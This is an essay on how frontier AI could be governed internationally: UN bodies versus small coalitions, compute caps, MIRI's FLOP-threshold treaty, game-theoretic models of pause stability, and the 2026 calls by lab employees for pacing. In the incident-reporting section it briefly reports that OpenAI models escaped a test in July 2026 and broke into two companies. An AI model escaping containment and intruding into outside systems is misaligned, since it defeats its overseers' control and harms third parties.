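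This system is open to every government and can work without any particular one, as the panel did after the United States voted against it. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that universal membership does not appear to limit states' participation. One of its cases is UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which all UNESCO members adopted despite strong opposition from Russia, Iran and others who wanted to leave AI to national governments. The United States was only an observer at the time, and the recommendation is not binding.

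The G77 and China also insisted that talks on the Global Digital Compact be "a States-led process". That gives small countries an equal voice, but much of the evidence about frontier AI belongs to companies, and a UN body can't make them share it.

Gerundino and colleagues want to complement the UN rather than replace it, but they doubt that multilateral bodies can act in time because of the rivalry between the United States and China, the dominance of private companies and the voluntary nature of most measures. Supporters of the UN can reply that its panel reported within five months of its appointment, and that governments can use the UN for science and training while they negotiate stricter terms elsewhere. This reply is much weaker for limits on training AI models, which would need the consent of a government that opposed even the panel.

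### A few states with frontier developers

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement among the NATO states and China to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. The cap would slow AI development without stopping it, because better algorithms and data would still improve the models. Signatories would raise the cap in stages as the risks came under control. Finke recommends a fixed first period in which a new organisation works out what evidence would justify raising it. Earlier arms-control and environmental treaties offer little guidance on this, because the ones Finke surveyed mainly set out how a member can leave, and none specified conditions for ending the whole treaty.

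Finke would let signatories withdraw at four months' notice, in case a state outside the agreement buys enough chips to train a model at the cap and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. This notice period is shorter than in most treaties, which makes signing less risky but also makes the agreement easier to abandon. Finke assumes that no signatory can switch off another's chips, so signatories would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

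The membership Finke assumes leaves out three countries that are important to the supply of AI chips. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, South Korea makes much of the memory they need, and Japan supplies essential materials and machines, but none of them is in NATO. A cap could begin without Brazil or South Africa, but it would be hard to enforce if these three suppliers sold freely to countries outside the agreement.

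In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, proposes starting with democracies. AI companies in these countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. He argues that a coordinated slowdown could allow time for safety work without giving up the American lead, even if Chinese developers kept going.

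Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives rough numbers for that lead. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely. At first, about 81 per cent of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, but this source shrinks as the gap closes. So there is some room for Amodei's slowdown, but it is limited. Gan also finds that some domestic rules could lower the risk of catastrophe at home but raise it worldwide, because they slow the leader late in the process and let a less careful follower catch up when AI is already very capable.

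### A US–China agreement that others join

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the United States and China in charge from the start. The two countries would form an executive council, add other powerful states as needed and bring in nearly every country over time. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction.

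Their agreement measures training in FLOP, the number of basic calculations a training run uses.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| More than 16 top-end chips (H100s or the equivalent) in one place | Only in monitored facilities |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence | Prohibited |

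The ban on research is the most controversial part. Scher and colleagues defend it by citing an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five years a developer could do with 10²⁴ FLOP what takes 243 times as much today. A limit on training alone would therefore weaken every year.

They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that if the US and China both paused without enforcement elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore propose controlling exports of chips and chip-making equipment to countries that don't join, imposing sanctions where necessary and, as a last resort, disrupting a dangerous project.

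The agreement's main weakness is that neither the US nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign it. Scher and colleagues concede this, but reply that leaders would act if they understood that the chance of extinction may be 10 per cent. That seems optimistic, since most G20 governments signed a warning of catastrophic harm at Bletchley and then moved on to other subjects. Scher and colleagues argue more convincingly that governments can begin with transparency and confidence-building and take harder steps later. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 is an early step of this kind.

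Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up the American lead. Other plans would keep it, but Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib also argues that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. Plan A in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* offers China more. The two countries would delay superintelligence until 2040, all AI research would become public, and dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the frontier.

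Critics of Plan A worry about cheating. The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10 per cent chance that a covert project would both stay hidden and move fast enough to win, and concludes that it would not be worth trying. One reader objected that China would gain from signing and cheating even if its covert project failed, because the deal would slow the United States. The objection is fair, but China would also have to slow its own open projects, under inspection.

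### How long a pause could last

Gan models a pause as a game between two countries. Both gain from it, because a catastrophe becomes less likely and neither falls behind. Each could also gain by advancing in secret, so each pays to monitor the other. The pause can hold as long as neither country has to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating than it gains from cooperating.

Advances in chips make the agreement harder to sustain over time. In the example, computing power doubles every six months even while both countries obey the agreement. At the start, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier. Two years later it would need only 5.74 months, so the leader would have less time to respond and would need to monitor more closely. Once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth.

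| Assumption | How long cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

Plan A needs a pause of 60 months, from 2035 to 2040. The figures come from assumed costs and payoffs, so they are not a forecast, but the direction is plausible. An agreement that also limited the supply of new chips would leave more time.

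In the model, fairness also conflicts with security. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Terms that let China catch up would make a deal more attractive to Beijing but harder to police. Plan A tries to avoid this conflict through what it calls mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side can punish cheating by destroying the other's computing capacity, without having to win a race. The countries in Gan's model can respond to cheating only by restarting development.

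### Cooperation among institutes and scientists

Technical cooperation requires much less of governments than a treaty does. Several countries' AI safety institutes formed an international network in November 2024. Institutes that run the same tests in the same way can compare results and warn their governments about a dangerous model, even if those governments have not agreed on a treaty.

China was not formally involved in the network. Its absence hurts testing less than it would hurt a limit on training, because many of the strongest Chinese models are open and any institute can download and test them. Losing the United States would be worse, since most of its strongest models are closed and outsiders need the developer's permission to examine them thoroughly.

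An AI safety institute also depends on its government's interest in safety. Gerundino and colleagues point out that the American institute's mandate no longer includes AI safety. They propose a network that leading scientists would run independently of governments. It could start with one or two projects, such as an index of frontier capabilities and risks, and later draft standards for formal standards bodies to review.

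Their main precedent is the Human Genome Project, in which 20 institutes from six countries, including the United States and China, worked under a voluntary agreement. Participants released longer stretches of DNA sequence within 24 hours of producing them and kept no privileged access. The comparison makes AI research look somewhat better suited to data sharing than it is, because genome scientists produced their own data, while the most useful data on frontier models belong to competing companies.

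Amodei's first step might help with that. Each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check the training process as well as the finished model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. They could supply facts for an international agreement, though a foreign government might not trust people an American company had let in.

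### Which countries each task needs

The best argument for broad membership is that people in Kenya or Peru would suffer from a catastrophe caused by a frontier model, yet have no say in how companies train it. Broad membership also has practical value, because every country that uses AI has hospitals, banks and power grids that a model could attack, and a country that joins no agreement could become a convenient place for a secret data centre.

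A small group has the advantage in negotiating technical limits. Its members have most of the chips and the people who know how to use them, and fewer governments can veto an agreement. Verification is also simpler. If each member insisted on inspecting every other member itself, two countries would need two inspection programmes, while 20 would need 380. A shared inspectorate that all 20 trusted would avoid most of that work.

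The choice between breadth and effectiveness is easier to make one task at a time.

| Task | Who has to take part | If a major AI power stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Shared science | Researchers from many countries | The work continues, with less inside information |
| Incident reporting | States with frontier developers to send warnings; all states to receive them | Others may learn of an incident only when it reaches them |
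| Testing standards | Developers, skilled testers and large markets | Buyers can still demand the tests, but outsiders see less of closed models |
| Limits on training | The United States, China and the chip suppliers first; later any country with enough chips | The limit fails, because the absent power can keep advancing |

Incident reporting needs to include both the countries where AI developers are based and the countries their systems could harm. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the OpenAI models that escaped a test in July 2026 broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The next victim could be a ministry in a country with no AI developers, which would not receive warnings sent through a channel between Washington and Beijing. The G20 or the UN could pass warnings on, but only if the developers' home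 governments sent them.

There is a strong case for negotiating limits on AI training among a few countries first. Scher and colleagues agree with supporters of the UN that nearly every country should eventually belong, so they disagree largely about who writes the terms. Countries that join late must accept a text that others drafted, and a US–China deal could preserve those two countries' advantage for decades. Scher and colleagues propose offering newcomers security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals grew in a similar way, from a few dozen signatories to every country, by restricting trade with outsiders and funding poorer members. But industry soon found substitutes for those chemicals, whereas a country that gives up more capable AI has no obvious substitute.

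### The 2026 calls for pacing

AI companies and their staff began asking for international coordination in mid-2026. In June, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai describes a similar proposal, in which frontier laboratories in several countries would stop together and verify that the others had stopped.

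On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a version with 1,224 signatures, while Willison (2026) counts 1,324. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Mowshowitz points out that they asked for preparations for a future slowdown, not for anyone to slow down yet.

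The statement does not name a forum. Fortune (2026) found its language careful and slightly vague, possibly because of the political climate. The Trump administration had recently suspended two Anthropic models for several weeks under export controls and delayed the full release of an OpenAI model. More than a thousand people from rival companies would also have found it harder to agree on whether the UN, the G20 or a meeting with China should lead the effort.

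Company leaders were no more specific about the venue. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said after the July break-ins that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt. In September Pachocki called for governments around the world to make international coordination a top priority, in a passage quoted in Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026). Amodei proposed in his three steps that democracies should coordinate first and authoritarian governments later, but he named no institution. In November he called a pause infeasible and undesirable, and wanted the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

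The White House chose a domestic approach, a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed it. That same week, the president rejected appeals to cooperate with Beijing, although he and Xi had just agreed to hold talks, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Five weeks after the employees' statement, the government they had petitioned asked other G20 members at Chapel Hill not to create new AI regulators.
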